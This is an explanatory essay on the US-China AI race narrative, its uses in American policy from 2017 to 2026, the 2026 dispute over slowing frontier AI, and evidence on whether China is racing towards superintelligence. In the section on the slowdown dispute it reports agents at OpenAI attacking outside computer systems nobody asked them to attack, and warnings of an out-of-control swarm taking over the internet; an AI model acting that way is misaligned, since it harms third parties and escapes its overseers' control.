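# National AI races and state crash programmes: do they feed on themselves, and can they be stopped?

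## What are a national AI race and a state crash programme?

A national AI race is a contest in which countries try to build advanced artificial intelligence before a rival does. The phrase nearly always refers to the United States and China. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models and computing power, describes the two as far ahead of everyone else in *Geopolitics of AI*. A state crash programme is a government effort that spends money and suspends normal rules to reach one technical goal as fast as possible. The usual example is the Manhattan Project, through which the United States built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War.

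Politicians and analysts who discuss national AI races and state crash programmes together tend to claim that talk of a race has shaped policy, that one state's racing pushes its rival to race harder, and that a large state programme is hard to stop once begun. Any of these claims can be true while the others are false. Distinguishing them requires defining some terms, starting with the term for what the winner of such a race would get.

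### The prize

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as skilled people. One such system could prepare a company's accounts, debug its software and plan its laboratory experiments, without anyone rebuilding it for each job. Definitions differ, however. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, require AGI to match the most competent humans in every cognitive domain, while Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, require a match only on most tasks. People using different definitions can therefore disagree about whether the same system is AGI.

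Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human. Rendall and colleagues suggest that the gap might be as wide as the one between people and frogs. An example would be a system that did decades of a national laboratory's weapons research in a month.

Since September 2026, "superintelligence" has had a second meaning in American government documents. An executive order, The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), made "Super Intelligence" the administration's name for all AI. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reports that the order borrows its definition from the existing legal one for artificial intelligence. That definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set, which is broad enough to include a spam filter.

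A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. For example, if one state's AI could find every missile submarine and mobile launcher of a nuclear-armed rival, the rival could no longer count on striking back and would have to do as it was told. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, use a stricter definition, which also requires the holder to be able to keep its position indefinitely. They doubt that AI could provide this, because the holder would have to reduce the expected damage from retaliation below a disastrous level, which requires meeting many difficult technical conditions at once. But they note that foreign governments may act on the fear of such an advantage whether or not it is possible.

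### Competition, race and arms race

Two countries compete in AI when both develop it and each wants to do well. Competition becomes a race when each puts being first ahead of other aims, such as safety. A laboratory can compete with a foreign one and still run its full three months of safety tests. It starts racing if it drops the tests because the foreign laboratory's similar model is due next week.

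Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define racing to AGI in much the same way, by what primarily drives an actor's decisions, and derive two priorities from it: avoid any rule that would slow one's own developers, and try to slow the rival's. The US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, put the trade-off bluntly when ordering AI into military systems, in a statement that Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, quote: "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". (Alignment is the problem of getting AI to act as its makers intend.)

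Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think a race needs a finish line. They note that nobody speaks of a "GDP race", because growth has no end point, whereas a decisive strategic advantage would give an AI race one. Arbel and Tokson, who are law professors, reply that AI has no end point comparable to planting a flag on the Moon, because capabilities keep accumulating and rivals copy them quickly. This disagreement about the prize doesn't affect the definition of racing, which concerns motives, so states can race for a prize that doesn't exist.

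Race framing means describing AI development as a contest between nations that one of them will win. The White House's 2025 AI Action Plan, for example, has "Winning the Race" in its title. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) assessed the risks of the race narrative as well as those of an actual race. A government can talk of a race and still do things that a racer would avoid. The US has repeatedly loosened its export controls, which limit sales of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China, for instance by letting Nvidia ship its powerful H200 chips there under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that the US government has not consistently adopted a racing posture.

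An arms race is a race for military advantage. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) applies a test for arms races that the political scientist Michael Wallace proposed in 1979. Under this test, two or more nations of roughly comparable strength, with closely linked foreign and defence policies, must raise military spending abnormally fast at the same time. The pressure to do so must come from the military competition itself, not from domestic causes. Defence spending normally grows about 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation; in an arms race, growth exceeds 10 percent and can reach 20 or 25.

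By that standard, the 2021 article found no arms race in AI. It cited an estimate of $5 billion for US military AI research in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 percent of the defence budget. That figure is now old, and the test also suits AI poorly, because AI is a general-purpose technology, closer to electricity than to a missile, and much of the spending that ends up mattering to an army may never appear in a defence budget. James Lewis of CEPA, a foreign-policy think tank, points out that anyone could count battleships, but there is little agreement on which statistics show who leads in AI.

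### When one side's effort feeds the other's

In a self-reinforcing race, each side's effort causes the other to increase its own. For example, country A announces a giant data centre, country B responds by ordering two, and A then doubles its own order.

The word "causes" is the most important one here. Two countries may both spend more on AI without responding to each other, simply because chips have improved or customers want the products. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) similarly distinguishes reciprocal arms races from parallel modernisation. The two can look identical from the outside for years.

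One reason to expect a real reaction is the security dilemma, in which what one state does to feel safe makes another feel less safe. The theory that such reactions build on each other is known as the spiral model. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* gives a military example. One state automates more of its forces so that they react faster. Its neighbour now has less time to respond in a crisis, so it automates too. Both end up with less human control and no advantage over the other.

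Making a rival less secure is not always a mistake. According to the same article, the political scientist Charles Glaser has argued that it can deter aggression, and that the problem is how the rival reacts. A security dilemma also does not always produce a self-reinforcing race, because the frightened state may lack the money to respond or may prefer to negotiate.

### Who builds frontier AI, and what governments control

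At the end of 2026, private companies build most frontier AI (the most capable systems), and most of those companies are American or Chinese. According to Quartz's summary of Stanford University's annual AI Index, the United States produced 50 notable models in 2025 and China produced 30. The index puts private investment at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. The Chinese figure excludes much state money. Government guidance funds, which invest public money in chosen industries, have put an estimated $184 billion into Chinese AI firms since 2000.

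The gap between American and Chinese AI depends on how it is measured, and a small gap in score can amount to half a year in time. In March 2026, the best American model led by only 2.7 percent, according to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index*. In October, Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* looked at cyber capabilities alone and found that the best open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), from the Chinese firm Z.ai, matched the best closed models of six or seven months earlier.

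Computing power is much less evenly spread. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent. Some AI developers rely on computing power that other companies own. OpenAI gets its computing power mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Google and Amazon.

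Governments own little of this, but they control things that the companies need:

- Chips. The United States began with restrictions on particular Chinese firms and then widened them to advanced chips, chip-making equipment and technical support, as *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) recounts.
- Energy. Data centres need large amounts of electricity, and public authorities decide on permits for power stations and transmission lines. Arbel and Tokson expect hardware, industrial capacity and electricity to be the ultimate bottlenecks.
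- Procurement. A government can buy what it does not build. Patell and Guest cite Pentagon awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI with a ceiling of $200 million.
- Law. States can require tests or licences, or merely ask. An American executive order of June 2, 2026 asks: it sets up a voluntary framework, which the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) describes, for developers to give the government access to certain advanced models before release.
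- Secrecy. The same order directs officials to create a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities, according to Armstrong Teasdale's *White House Executive Order on Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026). A state could go much further and classify the research itself. Rendall and colleagues do not yet see the level of secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race.

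### State programmes and races that a state encourages

In a state programme, the government sets the goal, pays for the work and can order it to stop. In a privately funded race that a state encourages, companies choose their own goals and raise money from investors, while the government removes obstacles, buys some of the products and publicly supports the effort.

The difference matters most to someone who wants to stop the effort. A government can end its own programme by cutting the budget. If it only stops encouraging a private race, the companies still have investors and competitors, so stopping them would probably take a binding law. Some of the racing may also have little to do with foreign countries. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the view that the existing race to AGI is between companies, most of them American.

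In late 2026, the United States government mainly encourages AI companies. When technology executives met President Trump at the White House in September, the terms were that they would press ahead, project optimism and police themselves, according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The government also runs its own AI programmes. The Energy Department's Genesis Mission makes awards for AI in science, and Giella mentions an announcement that listed 12 projects, on subjects such as chemical separations and the study of what lies underground. This is a state programme, but it has so many separate goals that it does not fit the term "crash programme" well.

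In a crash programme for AI, the government might set a date for AGI, take over company data centres, waive environmental reviews and competitive bidding, and put the researchers under secrecy rules. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress proposed an AGI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project.

China's guidance funds fall between private and public efforts because they put public money into commercial firms. A rival government may ignore the distinction and find a private race as alarming as a public one. Patell and Guest cite research finding that Chinese military researchers reacted to AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing system, by treating a private firm's abilities as an extension of American state power.

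How irreversible a programme or its effects are depends on how hard they would be to undo and how likely that is to happen. A programme can be much easier to undo than its effects. A government that rents computing power can let the contract lapse, but if its researchers have published a recipe for a new weapon, closing their laboratory will not make the recipe secret again.

Lock-in happens when the institutions, interests and habits built around a technology make it hard to give up. For example, a state AI laboratory might employ 10,000 people in one region, with local suppliers who depend on it, regional legislators who defend it, and an army that has trained its officers on its software. The government could still legally close it, but each year fewer of the people with the power to do so would want to.

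### Three separate claims

With these terms the three claims can be stated more exactly, and a made-up case for each shows how it can hold alone.

Race framing can shape policy without any escalation. For example, a parliament might repeal a safety law because ministers insist that the country must beat its rival. The rival's government might change nothing in response, and a new parliament might restore the law two years later. To show that framing mattered in a real case, one would need evidence that the law would have survived without the talk of a race.

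A race can also reinforce itself when every programme in it could still be cancelled. Suppose two defence ministries say nothing in public, but each has good intelligence about the other's data centres and adds computing power whenever the other does. Spending climbs steeply, but both rent their machines by the year and hire staff on short contracts, so either could stop at the next renewal if it accepted falling behind. To show that this race reinforces itself, we would need evidence that one ministry expanded because of the other and would not have done so anyway.

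A programme can also be nearly impossible to stop without a race. In a hypothetical case, a country with no rival in AI founds a national laboratory for medical research. The original project succeeds, the laboratory finds new work to justify its budget, and 20 years later no government dares to close it. Evidence that programmes are hard to stop has to come from attempts to end them, including attempts that succeeded.

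The claims can still be linked in practice. Arbel and Tokson argue that the race metaphor may create the race it describes. Leaders who believe in a race invest more, the rival sees the investment as hostile and responds, and the response seems to confirm that the race was real. This depends on the rival noticing the investment and caring about it, and it leaves open whether either side could later cancel what it had built.

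## How did the race with China enter American politics, and what has it been used for?

American companies and politicians began to speak of an AI race with China in 2017, the year China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Booz Allen, a defence contractor, and CSIS, a Washington think tank, soon said in a sponsored article in *The Atlantic* that the contest was at least as consequential as the space race. Since then, people have cited the race to ask for military contracts, to argue for restricting chip sales to China and later for promoting them, and to oppose safety laws. In autumn 2026, both sides of a dispute about slowing AI down cited it.

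The fullest history of the race framing is *When the Chips are Down* (2026), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Snell and Hashim. It traces the framing through sources such as newspaper advertisements, industry papers and congressional hearings, examines what the people using it wanted, and compares the American picture of China with Chinese plans and investment. The paper finds that technology companies used the framing for a broad agenda that included export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation, and that the picture of China behind it was often mistaken. Liu draws on the paper for a general audience in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Rendall and colleagues quote a stronger conclusion from Ó hÉigeartaigh, that the race narrative is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

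A history like this is good evidence of who made the argument and what they asked for, but weaker evidence that the argument worked, because a company that wanted a bill dropped usually gave several reasons and had lobbyists repeat them all. Its writers also have ties to the story. Liu discloses that Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which funded two of the institutions that seem to have shaped President Biden's chip policy.

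### Contracts and lenient rules, 2017 to 2021

One of the earliest uses of the race with China was to ask for money. According to a *New Yorker* report cited by Transformer, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials in 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of dollars of public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

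Mark Zuckerberg used the race with China to argue against regulation when he testified before the Senate in 2018. The political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users, and senators were asking whether his company needed new rules. Zuckerberg warned that if the United States restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, its companies would fall behind Chinese competitors that worked under different rules. Two years earlier he had been courting the Chinese government, with a well-publicised jog around Tiananmen Square.

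Defence officials and contractors made a similar argument for military AI. In 2019 the defence secretary, Mark Esper, cited China's ambitions when he called on technology companies to work with the armed forces. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. (These figures must leave out much of the spending counted in the $5 billion estimate for 2020 mentioned earlier, so they are useful only for the trend.) Scale AI won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022, and Palantir, whose chief executive also argued that America had to dominate AI, won contracts worth up to $10 billion. The companies that warned of a Chinese lead were therefore also selling the technology meant to counter it, although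 the Pentagon might have bought much of it anyway.

The National Security Commission on AI had more lasting influence. Congress created it, and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, chaired it. In its 2021 report, the commission told Americans to worry about China's plans, resources and progress. It recommended more federal research money, five times as much Pentagon spending on AI, closer ties between the Pentagon and commercial AI firms, and tighter export controls on chip-making equipment.

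Some of the people who later wrote the controls came from the same circle. According to Transformer, *Wired* traced the key work to a few officials who had overlapped at a Georgetown University think tank, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and at the White House science office. They included Jason Matheny, who had also worked at the commission, and Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan, who both became White House technology advisers. This is some of the best evidence that the framing shaped policy, because members of the same small group made the argument and later worked on the rule. But the controls might have come without any talk of a race, since a government can refuse to sell advanced chips to a rival's army for ordinary military reasons.

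### From restricting chip sales to promoting them

The Biden administration imposed broad controls on chips and chip-making equipment in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. After that release, a more specific version of the race became popular among officials, in which AGI was close, would arrive suddenly, and would give whoever had it first a decisive strategic advantage. If this is true, a delay of a few months could decide the outcome, so it makes sense for the United States to slow China down by any means it has. Chips were the obvious means, because China depended on foreign suppliers for the best ones.

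Biden's senior officials seem to have been blunter about the race with China in private than in public. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes a January 2025 article in which Axios reporters recalled background conversations with them. The officials had worried about ethics, misinformation and lost jobs, but in private, the reporters wrote, every move was "calculated to keep China from beating us to the AI punch". Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* gives a milder account, in which the Biden administration thought the United States could lead the race but might never win it outright. The two accounts may reflect the views of different officials.

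People outside government pressed a stronger version of the race argument. In 2024 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed an "entente" in which allied democracies would scale up AI quickly and restrict their rivals' access to chips. Authoritarian countries could then either become democratic and share the economic benefits, or face a superior military. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, also called in 2024 for a trillion-dollar build-out of computing power and energy. He then launched a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres. Transformer reports that the fund now manages over $1.5 billion.

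On January 20, 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that performed close to the best American ones and seemed to have cost far less. The investor Marc Andreessen called it AI's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, said R1 showed that Trump had been right to revoke Biden's executive order on AI, because the order had hampered American companies without regard to whether China would do the same to its own. But Trump signed the revocation on the day R1 came out, so the model can't have been the reason for it.

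Amodei drew nearly the opposite lesson from DeepSeek and wrote an essay in favour of export controls. In an interview with ChinaTalk, he said that the cheap Chinese model had startled people who had not followed the technology and had missed a long trend of falling costs. He thought R1 roughly fit that trend and was no reason to give up on controls. Within weeks, people were citing the same model to argue both for freeing American companies from rules and for keeping chips from Chinese ones.

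Under Trump, the definition of winning changed. Several of his advisers rejected the idea that AGI was near; Sriram Krishnan called it "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". Sacks defined victory as a world that runs on American technology, and argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to learn to make its own. Nvidia, which sells the chips, called export controls "misguided" and said that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. The R Street Institute, which has no product to sell, makes the same case in *America Can Still Lose the AI Race*, arguing that obstructing China will not be enough because other countries are already turning away from American systems.

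The July 2025 AI Action Plan followed this approach. It opens by saying that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI, and it aims to win that race by getting other countries to adopt American technology. The decision to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China came later.

Phenomenal World (2025) argues that the change came partly because American technology firms had reached the limits of what they could earn under hardware controls and were looking for customers abroad. It adds that the controls may have spurred Chinese innovation as much as they contained it.

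Advocates of controls kept arguing for them. In December 2025, Chhabra (2025) testified to the Senate, this time on behalf of Anthropic, that access to advanced chips and the tools to make them was the most important controllable factor that could let China catch up. He also criticised the Biden administration, in which he had served, for acting too slowly.

"We must beat China" gives little guidance on chip exports until someone defines winning. Selling chips to China works against the United States if winning means building AGI first, but helps it if winning means gaining market share. The two definitions closely match commercial interests. The market-share definition suits Nvidia, which profits from sales to China, while the AGI definition suits Anthropic, which sells no chips and competes with Chinese models. That doesn't make either definition wrong, but because talk of a race fits both,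 it can't by itself explain why American policy moved from one to the other.

### The case against safety rules

In 2024 California's legislature debated SB 1047, a bill that would have made companies test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. Andreessen Horowitz, the investment firm that Marc Andreessen co-founded, paid for a website that urged Californians to contact their representatives and warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, but his stated reasons were different: it singled out models by size and cost and ignored how risky their uses were.

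A year later Newsom signed a lighter law, SB 53, which makes large developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Opponents could make the China argument just as easily in 2025 as in 2024, so the argument was not enough to stop every safety law. It may have helped to stop the stricter bill, but the veto is poor evidence of that.

At a Senate hearing in May 2025, Ted Cruz, a Republican, said that America had to beat China in the AI race, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, said that she wanted to win against China. Altman, who was testifying, asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which collects these examples, argues that the race framing has led the United States to sacrifice regulation at home. But a politician can accept the race and still want rules. In his farewell address, Biden said both that America must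 lead China and that AI could create new threats without safeguards.

OpenAI's submission to the AI Action Plan, also from 2025, went furthest in tying its proposals to China. Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of the country, with at least one in every proposal. OpenAI cited the need to beat China as a reason to build data centres faster, buy more AI for the government and loosen copyright limits on training data. The connection is reasonably direct for data centres, because computing power affects how fast a country can develop AI. It is less direct for copyright, where the argument holds only if Chinese developers gain a lot from looser rules at home and no licensing scheme could close the gap.

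The finished plan gave the industry much of what it wanted. It called for the government to buy more AI, especially for the Pentagon, remove regulatory barriers, speed up infrastructure projects and discourage states from regulating AI. Similar arguments then appeared in elections. OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a political fund that raised over $100 million and opposes policies it thinks would help China gain superiority in AI. The American Edge Project, a group funded by Meta, ran television and Facebook advertisements about the race.

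AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* explains that the framing wins these companies support from their own government, and perhaps from others that want to keep up. It also lets them present calls for accountability as harmful to the nation, not just to innovation. Samm Sacks of New America, a think tank, describes the effect in Washington this way: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done."

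In 2026 the race with China was an influential argument against regulating AI, but an administration determined to stay ahead still held back an American company when it saw a concrete danger. In May Trump reportedly postponed an order on AI safety. Moriarty (2026) reports in *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China* that in June Sacks, who had by then left the White House, said the American lead was only six to nine months and that overregulation could lose it. Trump's order that month kept government review of new models voluntary, but the government also banned two of the country's most advanced models, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for a couple of weeks. According to Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, officials feared that users could get around the models' cybersecurity safeguards, and they had to use export control law because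 the country has no safety law specific to AI.

### The 2026 dispute over slowing down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on the industry on September 12, 2026 to slow the growth of its models' capabilities, because AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors and a swarm of AI agents at OpenAI had attacked outside computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He wrote that a more capable swarm that was equally out of control might take over the entire internet within six to twelve months.

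His plan has three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees, and Anthropic promised to do this immediately. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from their governments because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Democratic governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

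*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) explains that, in the second step, Amodei would let democracies slow down only by the length of their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. If democracies slowed down by more, those projects could pull ahead. Amodei thinks the projects would then take the risks that American companies were avoiding or use AI-driven drones to dominate democracies militarily.

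Amodei writes that even a year or two of extra time could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used it well. But in June Sacks put the lead over China at six to nine months, and in October Epoch AI estimated it at six or seven months for cyber capabilities. If those figures are about right, democracies that slowed down alone would gain well under a year before China caught up. The rest would have to come from an agreement with China or from a longer lead, and Amodei asks for both. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that his demands include an end to sales of powerful chips and chip-making equipment to China, and a crackdown on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad.

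Altman and Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, backed the call. Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella also indicated agreement. Trump rejected it the next day while visiting Ireland. *While Obama urges Democrats to make AI a campaign issue* (2026) reports that he accepted a need for some regulation but worried about giving up America's edge over China, and that he thought winning would itself help with the risks, though he didn't explain how. On September 14 he posted that there was a conspiracy against AI and data centres, and that "the only one that is happy about it is China". *Trump Slams Anthropic CEO Who Sounded Alarm About AI Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) quotes this passage and his slogan, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

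Trump and Amodei agree that a Chinese lead in AI would be bad, but they disagree about what the American lead is for. Amodei would use it up to allow more time for safety work. Trump wants to keep all of it, which makes sense if the dangers of AI are a hoax, as he said. They mainly disagree about how dangerous AI is, and facts about China can't settle that question.

Sacks's reply had less to do with China. In the posts that Garekar quotes, he said Amodei's plan smacked of "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect established firms from newer rivals. He argued that if Anthropic found its own unreleased models frightening, it could slow down without anyone's permission. He added that its motives were not purely altruistic, because a company whose product enabled a damaging cyberattack would face enormous legal claims. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and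 OpenAI to slow down*, summarises Sacks's alternative as product liability in place of an approval regime. But a company that slows down alone loses ground to its American competitors, and Amodei had written that action by one company would not be enough.

Other critics attacked the China argument from opposite sides. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sided with Trump. Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei never shows how a lead in AI turns into military domination. A country might lead in benchmark scores but trail in robotics, or have an excellent model but too few factories to build drones. He also thinks Amodei contradicts himself in the essay by warning that AI may escape human control while assuming, when he writes about China, that it will obey whichever state owns it.

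Amodei could fairly answer that he fears both outcomes, and his passage on China mentions both. Bauschard's first objection is harder to answer, because showing that a lead is dangerous requires explaining what the leading side could do to the other, for how long, and why the other side could not defend itself.

China's commerce ministry took the essay as more evidence that the United States wants "technological hegemony in AI". The *Global Times*, a state newspaper, carried comments from three Chinese researchers, according to Stan. One of them, Xiang Ligang, complained that Amodei wanted China to cooperate while he tried to slow it down and widen the American lead. This is a practical problem for the plan. The export controls are meant to lengthen the lead that democracies can use up, but they also give Beijing a reason to refuse the agreement that the third step needs.

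In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned to legislation. It outlines five principles for a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. China still limits how far the proposal goes. Amodei calls a halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and again calls for both safety coordination with China and firm export controls. He also praises the White House for setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which came out of a Chinese state visit in September.

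The proposal may be better received in 2027. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, and Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that their leaders want an AI bill, though the White House may well oppose it.

### Conviction or interest?

One argument that the race framing is sincere and warranted is that if AI becomes a major source of military and economic power, it matters which governments have the best AI. In a paper setting out two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies must lead because the leaders will shape the rules and norms for AI. It also argues that they can lead, because they have a large advantage in computing power and need only avoid giving it away. On this view, the race framing describes a real conflict of interest between two states, even if the people using it benefit from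 it.

Some evidence also points to sincerity. Biden's officials stressed China most in private, where they had less reason to perform, although talking to a reporter on background still gave them a chance to make an impression. Anthropic has also turned away paying customers. Chhabra testified that in September 2025 it became the only frontier company to refuse service to firms anywhere that are majority-owned by companies based in China and other restricted regions. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University countered in the *Global Times* that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models and so gains when the US government treats Chinese AI as a threat.

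The argument that people invoke the race with China out of self-interest rests on how they have used it. Altman warned of China in 2017 while asking for billions of dollars, Zuckerberg did so when his company faced regulation, and in 2025 OpenAI cited China in support of every item on its list of requests. People have also invoked the race to support incompatible policies, as in the dispute over chips. When people use an argument to support whatever they already wanted, it probably isn't the reason they wanted it.

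*Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* (He and Heeks) reviews the academic and policy literature and concludes that the framing comes largely from securitisation, the process by which officials come to treat a subject as a matter of national security. AI invites this because the same system can have civilian and military uses. A defence official who sees a threat in every commercial model may therefore be sincere, and companies with products to sell have a reason to agree.

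In the Brookings discussion *Are the US and China really in an AI race?*, Edelman said that some people in both countries do see a race and let it guide their work, but that the idea doesn't drive most American policy. He said Americans rely on the idea because it is simpler than the economic reality.

Whether the race framing is accurate depends on what the Chinese government is trying to do, which people who use the framing have given surprisingly little attention. Their motives don't settle the question, since a chip company's self-serving argument may be correct and an honest official may have misread China. The history supports the narrower judgement that race framing has been most effective when it gave powerful people another reason to do what they were already inclined to do. The chip controls of 2022 are the most likely exception, because there the argument came first and some of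 the people who had made it went on to write the policy.

### Public opinion

Trump told communities that resisted data centres that they would end up "backwards and poor", and argued that China would be the main winner from a slowdown. But in a poll by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 61 percent of Americans, including 54 percent of Republicans, opposed a new data centre in their community, according to *Trump tells Americans not to 'kill the golden goose'* (2026). Many people in his own party therefore disagree with him about local construction, though they may still want America to beat China.

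To measure the effect of the race framing, a pollster would have to ask two randomly chosen groups about the same proposal, such as mandatory safety tests, mention China to only one of them, and compare their support. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment on AI regulation, so it is unclear whether the advertisements about falling behind China have changed many minds or hardly any.

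## Is China racing towards superintelligence?

On the public evidence to December 2026, the Chinese government is not racing to superintelligence. It plans to use AI mainly as a tool for the economy, and it has not gathered the country's computing power into one project. But several Chinese companies want to build AGI, and their models are only months behind the best American ones. There is much better evidence about what these companies can do than about what China's leaders want.

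A government racing towards superintelligence would probably name it or AGI as a goal, concentrate chips and money on a few projects, keep the results secret and waive safety checks that slowed the work. Each sign can mislead. A government might hide its goal, for example, or spend heavily on AI simply because the technology is useful.

### Declared goals

According to Transformer, the AI+ Initiative is China's most comprehensive plan for AI, and it doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. It is about spreading AI through many industries, and the most urgent problems it addresses are economic and demographic. The 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, does mention AGI, but promises only to "explore development paths" for it. The Chinese term for AGI is also more modest than the English one. It translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests a tool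 with many uses.

Chinese planners tend to compare AI with earlier general-purpose technologies. The country's top economic planning body likened it to the steam engine, electricity and the internet in *People's Daily*, a state newspaper. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, says the Communist Party has long asked what AI can do for its economic, political and social goals five years from now. On this view there is little reason to race, because a country that gets electricity a year late loses some growth but doesn't fall under the permanent control of the country that had it first.

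Ó hÉigeartaigh argues most directly that China is not racing in *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes his argument that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win. He calls the race story dangerous partly because it could be self-fulfilling. In *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, he contrasts China's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence.

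This argument works better for the Chinese government than for Chinese companies. The heads of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai) have all said they want to build AGI. In July 2026 Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, told his staff that the company would put its resources for the next two years into long tasks, teams of autonomous agents, full self-training and safety. Zimubang's *The Chinese company most like Anthropic wants to move three mountains* (2026) describes the first three as the way to AGI.

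By November Tang was calling recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve the process that builds them, a critical path to AGI, while warning that it would create new risks for human oversight (Li, 2026, *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI*). "The Last AI Built by Humans", a report by researchers from leading Chinese universities and technology companies, had already set out five stages towards such systems, according to CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* (2026).

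In *Trump on superintelligence*, Thibodeau (2026) says his impression is that Chinese companies now believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence, though he thinks this could change quickly. Chinese researchers also disagree about how to reach AGI. Zhu Songchun, who heads a Beijing institute for AGI, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the top prize in computer science, both think AGI will need a body that can act in the physical world. Anyone who agrees with them has less reason to put all their resources into ever larger language models.

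### Computing power and money

A state-led attempt at AGI would need a great many chips in one place, or at least under one authority. Transformer found no concerted move by the Chinese government to centralise chips. The state does have a programme of data-centre hubs in regions rich in renewable energy (Zhou 2026, *From Technological Change to Global Governance*), but these hubs are for a whole industry rather than a single AGI project.

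Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, draws on 35 years of work in the Chinese technology industry to argue that Chinese laboratories spend far more effort fighting each other than conspiring against the United States. He says neither government knew much about what DeepSeek was doing before January 2025. But he adds that the Chinese state can direct these companies when it sees a critical national interest, and that it recently pushed some of them to adapt their models to Chinese chips before release. Beijing could therefore still order companies to pool their computing power, though it hasn't yet.

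Chinese companies also have much less to spend. Transformer compares the roughly $2 billion that Zhipu had raised with the $13 billion that Microsoft alone had put into OpenAI. That comparison is out of date, because in July 2026 Zhipu sold new shares worth HK$31.4 billion (about $4 billion) and said it would spend it all by the end of 2027. The state-owned Bank of China has announced 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) for AI, but this is a promise of finance for the industry, and it is unclear how much will go to AGI.

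American companies have far more computing power than Chinese companies on any estimate. In *The Myth of the AI Race* (Foreign Affairs, 2026), Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official now at Stanford, puts the American companies' share of the world's total at about 70 percent and the Chinese companies' share at about 10 percent. Epoch AI's estimate for China was about half that.

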